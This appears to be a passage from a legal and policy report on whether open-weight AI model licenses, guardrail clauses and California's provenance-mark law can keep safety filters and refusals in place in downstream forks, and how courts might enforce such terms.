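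Here a use restriction clearly changed how a company treats derivatives. The publisher revised a policy, and the host, Civitai, complied within days, though it was plainly unhappy about the change. But the 563 derivatives had seen "very limited use" in the generator, according to Civitai, and people could still download them and use them where Civitai could not see what they made.

Civitai also announced that two older and more widely used models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, were unaffected, probably because of their licenses. SDXL came out under the *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License*, whose flow-down clause refers to the restrictions in the license itself and not to a policy on a website. Stability could tighten the rules for its newer models but no longer for these two.

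Civitai made a bigger change that May, for reasons unrelated to licenses, when it banned models designed to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* attributes the decision to pressure from payment processors and to new laws. Users responded by copying the banned models to another host, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes. Payment processors have more power to enforce rules than most publishers because they can threaten a site's income, but their pressure did not take the models off the internet.

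### Deterrence without court cases

McDuff and colleagues wrote in 2025 that responsible-use clauses had not yet been "tested in court". Hugging Face and Civitai removed material under their own site rules, so neither removal led to a ruling on whether a use restriction is valid. A publisher who sued would have to identify the user, prove the forbidden use, and show that the restriction bound that person. Even a publisher who won might collect little money because, as Mitchell points out, a lawsuit can recover only what the violator has.

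Defenders of these licenses can argue that a rule may influence people even without a lawsuit. Mitchell agrees that a credible legal threat can work surprisingly well, at least against people who read the terms and whom a publisher could find and hold accountable. Large companies often fit that description. For example, the *CreativeML Open RAIL-M Guide* from SK Telecom, a South Korean telecommunications company, explains that anyone who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion and distributes the result must keep the same use restrictions. The guide shows that the company takes the restrictions seriously, but not that it ever abandoned a project because of them.

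The licenses may also have influenced norms. The 2025 study notes that PEReN, a French government center for digital regulation, prefers very open models whose license "does not allow unethical usage". However, John Weitzmann of Wikimedia, cited in the Open Source Initiative's *On the emerging landscape of open AI*, argued that use restrictions are not effective.

The defenders' claim is most convincing for uses that are legal, profitable and visible, such as selling software that predicts who will commit a crime. A company considering such a product has lawyers and a reputation to protect, and the license may be the only rule forbidding the product. The claim is much weaker for fraud or child exploitation, because someone willing to risk prison is unlikely to worry about a copyright license. A flat ban on medical advice may even backfire, since it would probably stop careful hospitals but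 not sellers of fake cures.

Use restrictions can also give a company an indirect reason to keep a model's safeguards. A business that offers a chatbot based on Llama must not allow its customers to use the model for purposes that Meta prohibits. Refusals and filters are the easiest way to prevent such uses and to show Meta that the business tried. This incentive is weaker for an anonymous developer who uploads a model with its safeguards removed, because that developer has no customers to supervise and little reason to expect Meta to enforce the license.

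## Licenses that require a safeguard to stay in place

A safeguard clause makes removing a model's refusals a breach in itself, so the publisher doesn't have to wait for someone to commit fraud with the fork and then prove it. This is the most direct way for a license to keep safety properties in forks, but the clause is hard to word because it has to define what counts as a protection and which changes weaken it.

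### Hacktivismo's ban on spyware

The idea predates open-weight models. In November 2002, Hacktivismo, a group of hackers and human rights activists, released a license that let users sue governments that misused its software, as Fisher reported in *Hackers Fight Censorship, Human Rights Violations* (2002). The license also barred anyone from adding "spy-ware, surveillance technology, or other undesirable code" to a modified version, according to Hacktivismo's press release, *License To Chill*.

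Hacktivismo's reason, given in the license's introduction, was that a programmer could take a published program, add a keystroke logger and pass it on. Criminal law might already punish this, but a license term would also let the group sue for damages and a court order to stop it. Anyone who released a modified version also had to publish its source code, which made hidden additions easier to find.

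Hacktivismo recognized that this would not work against someone who kept the code secret. The introduction to its license describes a hypothetical police agency that builds a secret surveillance program out of a published hacking tool. Outsiders can't compare the two programs, so they can't prove that one came from the other. The publisher of an AI model has the same problem when a company modifies the model and offers it only as a service.

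Only Hacktivismo could enforce the license against a private person, but users could also sue a government that broke it. The license treated a government's use of the software in a project that violated human rights as a waiver of that government's immunity from foreign courts, though few courts would probably accept such a waiver. Still, letting users sue addresses one of Mitchell's criticisms of OpenRAIL-M, which is that it does not make clear whether a victim of misuse can enforce it.

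A ban on surveillance code would have covered the archive server in TeleMessage's fork of Signal, which a naming rule could not. But it would also have denied the app to customers who had to keep records. Hacktivismo accepted that it could not call its own license open source. It noted that, under the standard definitions, an open-source license may not forbid even the insertion of a virus.

### Guardrails, filters and attempts

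Under the October 24 version of NVIDIA's AI model license (NVIDIA, 2025), users lose their license if they "bypass, disable, reduce the efficacy of, or circumvent" a guardrail without a substantially similar replacement. The license defines the model to include its weights, software and configuration files, so the clause can cover a filter in the accompanying code as well as trained behavior.

Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image generators, requires anyone running the model under its *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* to do one of two things. They must either "implement and maintain" filters against unlawful or infringing content, using the company's filters or their own, or make sure that images are reviewed before anyone distributes or displays them. Someone who generates images at home and shows them to nobody could arguably choose review and never run a filter, although the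 license separately forbids generating illegal images.

The same license forbids removing "any security or protection" that the company uses with the model, or enabling functions that the model disables. That could cover trained safeguards as well as filters. For example, Black Forest Labs trains its models to suppress certain sexual imagery, and an adapter that restored it would probably break this term.

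The Gemma and Llama 4 policies mention safeguards only as single items in long lists of forbidden uses.

| License | What it requires | Does intent matter? | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Open Model License, October 2025 | Don't weaken a guardrail without a similar replacement | Not mentioned | The license ends automatically |
| FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1 | Filter or review output; don't remove protections | Not mentioned | The license ends automatically |
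| Gemma 1 to 3 | Don't attempt to circumvent safety filters | Probably, since an attempt implies a purpose | Google can end the agreement |
| Llama 4 | Don't intentionally remove safety measures | Yes | Meta can end the license |

Black Forest Labs has more control over customers who pay. Its *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* contain the same choice between filtering and review. Its *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2026) also let the company require reasonable filters that it provides or endorses. Customers must report usage data, such as how many images they generate, and delete a model if the company tells them to. These terms are much easier to enforce than a public license because Black Forest Labs knows who its customers are and can stop doing business with them.

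### How NVIDIA's clause came and went

NVIDIA's licenses did not always include a guardrail clause. Its community license of November 10, 2023 (NVIDIA, 2023) only encouraged users to adopt AI ethics principles. The first Open Model License, released on June 14, 2024, prohibited illegal uses such as unlawful surveillance, but a developer could remove a filter without violating the license.

*Cosmos 1.0 Guardrail* (NVIDIA, 2025) reproduces a version of the license dated January 6, 2025, which already contained the clause. Cosmos is a family of models that generate video for training robots, and the guardrail is a set of filters released with them. Anyone who weakened a guardrail automatically lost their rights under the license, with no exception for a replacement. NVIDIA (2025) kept the wording in its April 28 version. Earlier that month, NVIDIA (2025) had included nearly the same words in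 a list of prohibitions in a separate license, the Models Community License.

NVIDIA's grant begins by making the user's rights "explicitly conditioned" on full compliance, so the guardrail clause avoided the drafting problem that hurt Sun in its case against Microsoft. Sun's grant of permission to distribute Java did not mention the compatibility tests. If copyright protects model weights, NVIDIA could probably treat someone who stripped a guardrail and kept copying the model as an infringer. But unlike NVIDIA's 2023 license, this one does not require that person to delete the model.

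The October 2025 version added the exception for a "substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". On December 15, NVIDIA (2025) issued a separate license with no guardrail clause for its Nemotron language models. That license was irrevocable and would end only if the user sued someone for patent or copyright infringement over the model or its output. On April 2, NVIDIA (2026) released an Open Model Agreement with the same terms.

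The old and new licenses overlapped for a while. VentureBeat reported that Nemotron 3 Super came out under the October 2025 license and told companies to watch for the guardrail clause. NVIDIA then appears to have switched the model to the Nemotron license. An August overview (NVIDIA, 2026) lists the model under that license. In the Reddit post *Nvidia updated the Nemotron Super 3 122B A12B license*, user JockY celebrated the removal of "rug-pull clauses".

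On May 28 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that NVIDIA would use OpenMDW-1.1, a license it did not write, for future Cosmos and Nemotron models, among others. According to *For Approval*, a submission to the Open Source Initiative, anyone who distributes a model under OpenMDW-1.1 only has to keep the license text and notices. NVIDIA vice president Kari Briski said the company was helping to establish "a simpler, more consistent standard". The announcement does not mention the guardrail clause, which NVIDIA had already left out of its Nemotron license five months earlier.

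The clause still applies to some older models, and it can be hard to tell which version applies. NVIDIA's overview warns that the download pages for several Nemotron models link to a license on another website instead of including a copy, so the terms can change with no record kept alongside the model. In November 2026, a page for NVIDIA's Cosmos model *cosmos-transfer2.5-2b* still described the clause without the exception for replacements. A developer who relied on that page could have kept an unsuitable filter for fear of losing the license.

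A permissive license from NVIDIA also doesn't remove restrictions on the model NVIDIA started from. NVIDIA made Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, which screens text and images, by fine-tuning Google's Gemma 3. Its users must follow both OpenMDW and Google's terms, including Google's ban on attempts to circumvent safety filters.

### Harmless changes that weaken a guardrail

Suppose a hobbyist accidentally weakens an NVIDIA model's refusals while fine-tuning it into a recipe assistant. The guardrail clause covers anyone who reduces a guardrail's efficacy and does not mention intent. The hobbyist could argue that "guardrail" means a separate filter like the ones released with Cosmos, not a trained tendency to refuse. But the license counts the weights as part of the model and covers any guardrail "contained in" it, so NVIDIA could reasonably reply that the clause covers trained refusals too.

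If NVIDIA is right, the hobbyist's license ended without notice, and perhaps without either side knowing. The October 2025 exception would protect a hobbyist who had added a good filter. It is unclear from the license whether adding one later would restore the lost rights.

The Llama and Gemma terms are more lenient toward the hobbyist, because weakening a safeguard by accident is neither intentional nor an attempt. They are also easier to evade, because someone could deliberately choose training examples that weaken refusals and then claim this was a side effect. That excuse would be less convincing after abliteration, which targets refusals directly.

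The FLUX filter requirement works better when safeguards are weakened by accident. A user whose fine-tuning weakens the model's own safeguards, deliberately or not, must still filter or review the images. The user doesn't have to measure whether the fork became less safe, and Black Forest Labs doesn't have to prove why it did. Requiring users to maintain the filter also helps prevent neglect, though the license sets no standard for how well the filter must work or how often users must update it.

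Quantizing a model so that it fits on a laptop might lower its refusal rate on harmful prompts from 99 to 98 percent. NVIDIA's clause sets no minimum loss, so taken literally it covers even this small reduction in the guardrail's efficacy. A court might well ignore a drop of that size, but nobody could say in advance whether it would ignore a drop to 90 percent. The person quantizing the model would need to run safety tests before and after to measure the loss. A publisher could avoid much of this uncertainty by naming a test and an acceptable loss in the license, although a fixed test would have the same weaknesses as any published set of prompts.

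### Replacing a filter or testing it

The Cosmos guardrail shows why NVIDIA's exception for replacements was useful. It checks the user's prompt against a list of banned words, then has a language model classify it. After the model generates the video, one filter looks for unsafe frames and another obscures every detected face larger than 20 by 20 pixels. NVIDIA added the face filter partly to suit robotics and self-driving cars, where a passerby's identity rarely matters.

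A company that wants to train a care robot to recognize pain in people's faces would find this filter useless. Under the January 2025 license, turning the filter off or replacing it with a better one would have ended the company's license. Raising the size limit would have done the same, because the clause also protected a guardrail's settings. The company's only lawful option would have been to ask NVIDIA for a custom license.

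Under the October 2025 version, the company could replace the face filter with a "substantially similar" safeguard suited to its work, but it is unclear whether a check that the faces belong to invented people would qualify. The check would also protect real people's privacy, but it works differently and leaves faces visible. The license does not specify how to measure similarity or who judges it. If NVIDIA and the company disagreed, the company would find out only in court whether it had been infringing copyright all along.

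Safety researchers have a harder time under these clauses. A red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, may want to strip a model's refusals to see what a criminal could do with it. NVIDIA's clause has no exception for research. The researchers might argue that a locked, offline computer is an appropriate replacement for their purpose, since the license's definition of a guardrail includes security and authentication mechanisms. But it would be hard to justify calling a locked computer substantially similar to a refusal.

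The FLUX license permits noncommercial research but does not exempt researchers from the ban on removing protections. A careful university might therefore avoid research that requires removing them, while someone who wants to misuse the model would remove them anyway. A publisher could fix this by adding a short exception for good-faith security research that applies only if the researchers don't release the model without its protections.

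### Takedown requests from Black Forest Labs

Black Forest Labs says in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) that it monitors the developer community for misuse and sends takedown requests to websites, services and businesses that misuse its models. It does not report how many requests it has sent, how many succeeded, or whether any concerned a missing filter rather than illegal images. The statement is evidence that the company tries to enforce its licenses, but not that copies with the safeguards removed became harder to find.

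The company has better evidence about its unmodified models. It hired an outside firm, Cinder, to test its FLUX.2 models and several competitors with about 3,800 prompts designed to produce sexual images of children or of real people without their consent. Human reviewers classified the results. The FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models, and the company's safety training had removed 77 to 98 percent of the vulnerabilities found in earlier versions.

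But Black Forest Labs acknowledges that this evaluation "could not directly measure robustness to adversarial modification", such as fine-tuning or adding an adapter. It expects its safeguards to be harder to remove than those of other models. That may be true, but the tests did not cover any modified models, which are the main reason for a safeguard clause. Outside researchers could test this by trying to remove the safeguards, though the noncommercial license appears to forbid that without the company's permission.

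Black Forest Labs also doesn't use the clause for all its models. It released FLUX.2 [dev] and the 9-billion-parameter versions of FLUX.2 [klein] under noncommercial terms, but the 4-billion-parameter versions under the Apache license, which doesn't require a filter. These smaller models run on less powerful hardware, so hobbyists can use them more easily. For those users, the company relies on the models' safety training and on hosts such as Hugging Face and Civitai, which it expects to moderate uploads.

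### California's hidden-mark rule

The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), part of the state's Business and Professions Code, makes one kind of safeguard clause compulsory. The legislature passed it as SB 942 and amended it in October 2025 with AB 853, which postponed the act's start to August 2, 2026. The act covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California and has more than one million monthly visitors or users.

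These providers must put a hidden provenance mark in the images, video and audio that their systems create. As far as is feasible, the mark must identify the provider, the system and its version, the time of creation and the individual file, and it must be extremely hard to remove. Providers must also offer a free tool that detects the mark. The requirement does not cover text, including chatbot output.

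A provider that licenses its system must require by contract that the licensee keep the system's ability to add the mark. The provider must revoke the license within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has modified the system so that it can no longer add the mark. The licensee must then stop using the system.

The clause is easier to apply than NVIDIA's because it protects one defined function. A tester can generate an image with the fork and run the provider's detection tool on it. Accidental removal also matters less, because the legal test is whether the fork can still add the mark, regardless of why it stopped. A developer might lose the mark by rewriting the code that saves an image, but could restore it once someone pointed this out.

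The law also takes away the publisher's choice about whether to enforce the clause. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a provider left a license in force for 30 days after the deadline, it would owe:

30 × $5,000 = $150,000

The state's attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for this money and for legal costs. The sum is small for most companies with a million users, although the publicity might cost them more. If a licensee keeps using the system after losing the license, the law specifically provides for a court order and legal costs.

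The duty to revoke begins only when the provider knows about the change, and the law does not require providers to search for modified copies, so a provider that never looks may never have to act. It is also unclear how to count an open-weight model's users, since its publisher can count downloads but can't see how many people use each copy.

### New duties for hosts in 2027

From January 1, 2027, California will also regulate the sites where people find forks. Websites and apps that offer the source code or weights of generative AI systems for download in California may not "knowingly make available" a system that does not place the required disclosures. Large social media, file-sharing and messaging platforms and search engines will have to check content for provenance data and, where feasible, must not knowingly remove it.

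The rule for hosts could do more than a license clause to keep unmarked forks from spreading, because the publisher doesn't have to identify the anonymous uploader or show that the uploader agreed to a contract. The publisher can report the fork to the host, which then knows the mark is missing and risks a penalty if it leaves the fork online. Hosts could still offer a copy if they are somewhere California can't enforce the rule in practice.

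The rule's scope is uncertain, though. Only providers with more than a million monthly users have to include the mark, but the rule for hosts does not repeat that threshold. A host could read it as covering only those providers' systems and their forks, or as covering every hobbyist's image generator too. The penalties are also unclear. The law counts each day as a new violation for providers, large online platforms and makers of recording devices, but not for hosting platforms, so a host that kept an unmarked model online for a month might owe much less than a provider would.

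### Revoking an irrevocable license

In many open licenses, the publisher promises not to take back its permission. NVIDIA's Nemotron license and Open Model Agreement are irrevocable, and so is the copyright permission in the Apache license. If a provider covered by the California law released an image generator under one of these, the license would not require licensees to keep the hidden mark, and it would not let the provider revoke the license of someone who removed the mark.

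The provider could argue that the law itself gives it the power to revoke. The law requires providers to revoke and licensees to stop, and those duties would mean little if the word "irrevocable" in a license could defeat them both. A licensee could reply that the law requires the provider to put the necessary terms in the contract, so a provider that chose an irrevocable license has broken the law but cannot make the licensee bear the consequences. The text of the law doesn't settle this question or specify whether the duty to revoke applies to licenses granted before August 2026.

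NVIDIA's language models avoid this conflict because the law does not require a mark in text. Cosmos, however, generates video. If a future Cosmos model had enough users, OpenMDW-1.1 alone would not satisfy the law, and NVIDIA would need a separate agreement about the mark. NVIDIA's 2025 license for Cosmos would have fit better because NVIDIA could revoke it for listed reasons, including disabling a guardrail, and could update its terms to comply with new legal requirements.

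A publisher that wants to reassure developers without breaking the law could make its license irrevocable except when someone disables the mark, and give that person a day or two to restore it. Developers could then build on the model knowing exactly what would end their license, and most of those who disabled the mark by accident could restore it before the 96-hour deadline.

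## Whether license conditions bind people further down the chain

To enforce a use ban or a safeguard clause in court, a publisher needs either a copyright in what the other person copied or a contract with that person. Copyright is more useful because it binds people who have no contract with the publisher. But it is uncertain whether anyone owns a copyright in model weights, and people who run a safety-stripped model may have no contract either, because they may have downloaded it from somebody who never mentioned the publisher's terms.

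### Copyright in model weights

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that American copyright law probably does not protect model weights, for two reasons. The first is authorship. The US Copyright Office refuses to register material that a machine produces without a human's creative control, and it compares a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley think this comparison also fits training, because developers choose the data and the method but an automated process sets each of the billions of numbers. The second reason is that copyright does not cover procedures or methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning an input into an output.

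The best argument for copyright in model weights is an analogy to ordinary software. In 1983 a federal appeals court held that copying Apple's object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, was infringement even though people can't read it. Someone who downloads a model also copies the whole file. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form. That seems right for a base model trained on much of the web, but less obviously right for an adapter trained on a few hundred examples that its developer wrote. Henderson and Lemley, however, consider even deliberate steering, such as training a model to express a political viewpoint, too indirect to count as authorship.

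A publisher could instead claim copyright in the selection of the training data, but collecting everything available on the internet takes little creativity, and the publisher rarely owns the material. It could also train the model to memorize text the publisher owns, then argue that copying the model copies the text. Henderson and Lemley doubt that an AI company would try this, because authors are using the same argument to sue AI companies. The code that runs the weights is easier to protect, but users can usually run the weights with other software.

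Court rulings in 2025 left open whether a developer owns a model's weights. In March, a U.S. federal appeals court held in Thaler v. Perlmutter that a work must have a human author to be copyrighted. It didn't have to decide how much human involvement is enough, because Stephen Thaler had named his machine as the only author of a picture. In November, courts in London and Munich disagreed about whether weights can contain copies of the works used in training. The London court found that Stable Diffusion stored no copies of Getty Images' photographs, while the Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorized song lyrics.

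The publisher of an agent program is in a stronger position, since copyright clearly protects code that people write. But the Copyright Office requires applicants to disclaim the parts of a work that AI generated. If an AI model wrote most of an agent, including its permission prompt, the developer may have no copyright in the prompt code that a fork removes.

### When breaking a term is infringement

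Even if the publisher owns a copyright, breaking a license term infringes that copyright only if the term is a condition of the license. Sun faced this problem when it tried to enforce its compatibility tests against Microsoft.

The leading open-source case is Jacobsen v. Katzer. Robert Jacobsen managed a software project for controlling model trains. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of its files into a commercial product without the authors' names, the copyright notices or a description of the changes, all of which the project's license required. The trial court treated these requirements as covenants, so it saw no basis for an injunction under copyright law. In 2008 the Federal Circuit, an appeals court, disagreed because the license allowed copying "provided that" the user met the requirements, and under California law that phrase normally creates a condition.

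Two years later the Ninth Circuit added a second test in MDY v. Blizzard. MDY sold Glider, a program that played the online game World of Warcraft while its user was away. Blizzard, the game's publisher, banned such bots in its terms of use and argued that players who ran Glider lost their license, and therefore infringed its copyright whenever their computers loaded the game into memory. The court held that the ban was a covenant, and that breaking a term can infringe copyright only if the breach involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or adapting the work. Running a bot did not copy or alter the game. Without this limit, a software publisher could turn any conduct it disliked into copyright infringement.

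A ban on harassment would probably fail the MDY test. Someone who harasses a neighbor with an AI model loads the weights into memory, but so does every other user, and harassing someone involves no further copying. Beginning the ban with "provided that" would not solve this.

A safeguard clause is more likely to pass, because abliteration alters the weights and publishing the result distributes a modified copy. Both acts involve exclusive rights if copyright covers the weights. NVIDIA's 2025 license, which made its whole grant conditional on compliance, would probably have passed both tests. The FLUX license's rule that users must filter or review images is closer to Blizzard's bot ban, because a person can skip both steps without changing the model. Similarly, in agent software, a developer who deletes the permission prompt from the code has adapted the program, but a user who turns the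 prompt off in the settings has only used it.

### When the publisher has only a contract

If a publisher has no copyright in the weights, it can try to sue for breach of contract, but it would first have to show that the defendant accepted the terms. Henderson and Lemley report that most American courts will enforce a website's terms if the link to them is conspicuous. Meta and Stability AI easily meet this standard on their official download pages, where users must click to agree. But people can also use Stable Diffusion through another company's website that shows no terms, and uploaders often change or omit a model's license.

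Federal copyright law can also defeat a claim under a valid contract. Contract claims arise under state law, and federal copyright law preempts, or overrides, state-law claims that give someone much the same rights as a copyright. Courts disagree about which contract claims are preempted. In 1996 the Seventh Circuit ruled in ProCD v. Zeidenberg that a contract is not equivalent to a copyright because it binds only the people who made it, and many courts have followed that ruling. In 2022 the Second Circuit held that copyright law preempted a claim by the song lyrics website Genius, which accused Google of breaching its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that it was trying to use a contract to control copying.

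In 2024, Judge Alsup of the federal district court in Northern California went further in a case about a data company that copied and sold posts from X. Users owned the posts, but X tried to use its terms of service to stop the company. Alsup held that X was trying to create "its own private copyright system". He emphasized that X had imposed the same terms on hundreds of millions of people, so they were unlike a contract negotiated between two companies. A standard license for an open-weight model has the same weakness because it also imposes the same terms on everyone who uses the model.

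A ban on harassment is fairly safe from preemption, since copyright law doesn't regulate harassment. Henderson and Lemley also expect bans on harmful uses to fare better than bans on competition. A safeguard clause is more likely to be preempted because it restricts modification, which copyright law does regulate. A safeguard clause therefore works best when the publisher owns a copyright and may fail otherwise, while a use ban is mainly useful as a contract.

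A publisher could reduce this risk by requiring people to do something, such as run a filter and report abuse, instead of forbidding them to modify the model. A California lawsuit over the software in Vizio's televisions gives this approach some support. DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024) reports that the court let a contract claim for the software's source code go ahead, holding that copyright law did not preempt it. A duty to run a filter is similar because copyright law gives owners no right to demand either source code or filtering. The duty would still bind only people who agreed to it.

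### A model that passes through three people

Suppose a publisher releases a chat model under a license with a safeguard clause and a flow-down clause. A accepts the license on the publisher's website, removes the model's refusals, and uploads the result under the MIT license without mentioning the original terms. B compresses A's model to fit on a laptop and uploads the smaller version. C downloads B's version and runs it.

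The publisher has a contract with A, who has broken both clauses, but not with B or C, who have seen only the MIT license. That license requires them to keep A's notice if they pass the model on, but it has no terms about refusals.

If the publisher owns a copyright in the weights, the MIT label doesn't protect B. A can't give away rights that belong to the publisher, so B has copied and distributed the model without permission, even if B acted in good faith. C has also made a copy by downloading it. B might want to sue A for the mislabeling, but the MIT license disclaims any warranty that the work is free of infringement.

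| | Contract with the publisher? | If the weights are copyrighted | If they are not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strips and uploads the model | Yes | The publisher can sue for breach of contract, and for infringement if the clauses are conditions | The publisher can sue for breach of contract, unless copyright law preempts the claim |
| B compresses and uploads it | No | The publisher can sue for infringement | The publisher has no clear claim |
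| C runs it | No | The publisher can probably sue for infringement | The publisher has no clear claim |

Google's Gemma terms are written to apply regardless of where someone got the model. That helps if Google owns a copyright in the model, because a person who rejects the terms then has no permission to copy it. Without a copyright, Google would have to show that the person agreed to the terms, which it can't do by pointing to a document they never saw. If someone knew about the original license and encouraged a licensee to break it, the publisher might sue them for interfering with its contract, but Henderson and Lemley think preemption limits such claims too.

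Passing the terms on would be of limited help. Mitchell reads OpenRAIL-M's flow-down clause as a duty to make the restrictions enforceable, not to enforce them. Normally only the parties to a contract can sue on it. If A had passed the restrictions on, A could sue B but would have little reason to, and the publisher normally could not sue because it is not a party to their agreement. Mitchell would also prefer the clause to require that users "agree to comply", rather than just comply, because lawyers associate the word "agree" with a contract. Henderson and Lemley note that another lawyer, Kate Downing, also questioned whether such terms are enforceable in her 2023 essay "AI Licensing Can't Balance Open with Responsible".

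A publisher can avoid part of this problem by licensing each recipient directly. Under the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL), a common open-source license, everyone who receives a copy gets a license from the original owner, whoever passed it to them. In this chain, B and C would then have the owner's permission only if they accepted the owner's terms. This works well for program code, but for weights it still depends on copyright.

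### Deleting an added restriction

The AGPL also lets recipients remove some terms, which matters to anyone who wants to add a safeguard clause to it. As *Neo4j, Inc. v. PureThink, LLC* (N.D. Cal. 2023) summarizes the license, Section 10 forbids adding any "further restrictions," and Section 7 lets a person who receives the software with such a restriction remove it.

Neo4j, a database company, tested these sections. In May 2018 it released a version of its software under the AGPL's text combined with the Commons Clause. According to the Northern District of California (2021), the added terms barred people who had not paid from reselling the software and from selling certain support services. PureThink, a consulting firm and former Neo4j partner, relied on Section 7 to remove the clause. The firm and its founder, John Mark Suhy, promoted a fork called ONgDB as a free and open-source version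 of Neo4j's product.

The district court sided with Neo4j. Because the AGPL uses "you" for the licensee, the court concluded that the two sections stop a licensee from adding restrictions but leave the copyright owner free to do so (quoted in the Open Source Initiative's *User beware*). In 2022 the Ninth Circuit agreed that calling ONgDB free and open source was "literally false", reasoning that Section 7 covers only restrictions that an earlier licensee had added. That decision concerned only a preliminary injunction (Software Freedom Conservancy, *Bad Early Court Decision for AGPLv3 Has Not Yet Been Appealed*), and the court marked it as not precedent (Mitchell 2022, *OSI Neo4j PureThink*).

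Suhy's side later appealed the main ruling. In January 2025, the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects and enforces their licenses, filed a brief arguing that Section 7 gives everyone an absolute right to remove such terms. Neo4j had chosen to adopt the whole AGPL, including Section 7, and the Conservancy urged the court not to rescue the company from a poor choice. The Free Software Foundation, which wrote the AGPL, also filed a brief addressing what it considered Neo4j's misstatements about the license. The appeal was still pending in March 2025.

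Suppose the developer of an AGPL coding agent adds a clause requiring every fork to keep the permission prompt, and a fork's maintainer adds a stronger sandbox and a clause protecting it. Oddly, the district court's reading would let anyone who receives the fork delete the maintainer's clause but not the developer's. On the Conservancy's reading, recipients could delete both. A developer who wants the clause to last would do better to use a license that has no deletion rule, such as MIT or Apache.

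### Lawsuits by people other than the publisher

Publishers often have little reason to sue, so it matters whether somebody else can. Someone who is not a party to a contract can sometimes enforce it as a third-party beneficiary. Sonar's *Will the new judicial ruling in the Vizio lawsuit strengthen the GPL* gives the example of a baker who agrees to deliver a cake to a customer's mother, who can sue if it doesn't arrive. In California she would have to show that she would benefit from the contract, that a motivating purpose of the contract was to benefit her, and that letting her sue fits the contract's goals and what the parties reasonably expected.

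The Software Freedom Conservancy is trying to extend this idea to open-source licenses. It bought a Vizio television in 2018 and found software on it under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires distributors to share source code. The Conservancy had not written the software, so in 2021 it sued Vizio as a buyer. Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* describes two arguments. One is that the license is meant to benefit everyone who receives the software. The other is that Vizio made its own promise, because a menu on the television offered the source code and a Conservancy employee accepted through customer support.

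In February 2026 the court ruled that a jury must decide both issues. It considered the buyer's right to sue unsettled, partly because evidence of the intent behind the license was in dispute. According to PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial*, the trial was scheduled to begin on August 10, 2026.

An earlier order in the case shows how closely a court may follow a license's wording. In *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2025), issued by Orange County Superior Court on December 23, Judge Sandy Leal considered whether Vizio also had to let buyers install modified software on their televisions and keep the devices working. Baker Botts reports that Leal found no such duty in version 2 of the GPL. The Conservancy called the ruling irrelevant, saying it had never argued that a modified television must keep working. Similarly, an AI license that requires people to pass on a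 filter's code may not require them to keep the filter running. Publishers who want both would be safer writing both into the license.

A win for the Conservancy would help people harmed by a fork less than it would help buyers. The Conservancy received the product and wants what the license requires distributors to provide. A woman whose harasser used an AI model to make fake nude images of her received no product. She could argue that the license's ban on harassment exists to protect people like her, and the explicit right to sue that Mitchell proposed for victims would make that argument much easier. But she would still have to show that the harasser had agreed to the license, and a harasser in C's position would have received the model without the publisher's terms.

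Public authorities can sue downstream users without relying on the license. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued companies whose websites used modified open models to make intimate images of people without their consent. Henderson and Lemley report that the city brought the case under California's business law, and that no model publisher had sued over such images, even though the licenses for Stable Diffusion would almost certainly forbid them.

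### Takedowns, injunctions and damages

A publisher's cheapest remedy is a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Hosts usually remove the file to protect themselves from liability. If the uploader objects, the host can restore it after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner has sued. Meta sent such notices in 2023, when unofficial copies of its first Llama model appeared online. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta eventually gave up as the copies spread and uploaders began to contest the notices. To take those uploaders to court, Meta would have had to claim a copyright in the weights, and a judge might have rejected that claim. A broken promise alone doesn't justify a DMCA notice, although a host may still remove the model under its own rules.

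An injunction would be more useful than money against a company that keeps distributing an unsafe fork. But courts no longer presume, as they did in Sun's case, that copyright infringement causes irreparable harm. After Jacobsen won his appeal, the trial court refused him a preliminary injunction in 2009 because he had not shown evidence of actual harm. Katzer agreed to a permanent injunction and a payment of $100,000 when they settled in 2010. The publisher of a free model would face a similar difficulty, because a safety-stripped model mostly harms people other than the publisher. The publisher could claim harm to its own reputation, especially if the fork uses its name.

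Damages for breach of contract normally cover what the other side lost, which may be close to nothing when a model is free. Baker Botts sees the same difficulty for the Conservancy, though the court could order Vizio to hand over the code. Copyright law, by contrast, allows $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. But to get these sums, the owner must usually have registered the work before the infringement began, and the Copyright Office might refuse to register weights.

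An anonymous uploader is hard to sue under either theory. A copyright owner can subpoena a host for the uploader's identity, but the host may have only a disposable email address. If the uploader lives abroad, the publisher may also need a foreign court to enforce the judgment. Suing the companies that carry the file has become harder in some cases. Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court limited internet providers' liability for contributing to copyright infringement.

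Courts can still act when the defendant never appears. Law360's *Book Publishers Win $19.5M Default Judgment Against WeLib* reports that a judge awarded 13 major publishers $19.5 million against WeLib, a website that offered pirated books, and directed hosting companies and internet providers to disable its domains. The publisher of a model could ask for a similar order against a site that distributes copies with the safety properties removed. Unlike books, however, model weights may not be protected by copyright. If nobody appeared to defend the site, nobody would make that argument, though the judge could still raise the question.

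## Why the open source movement accepts some conditions and rejects others

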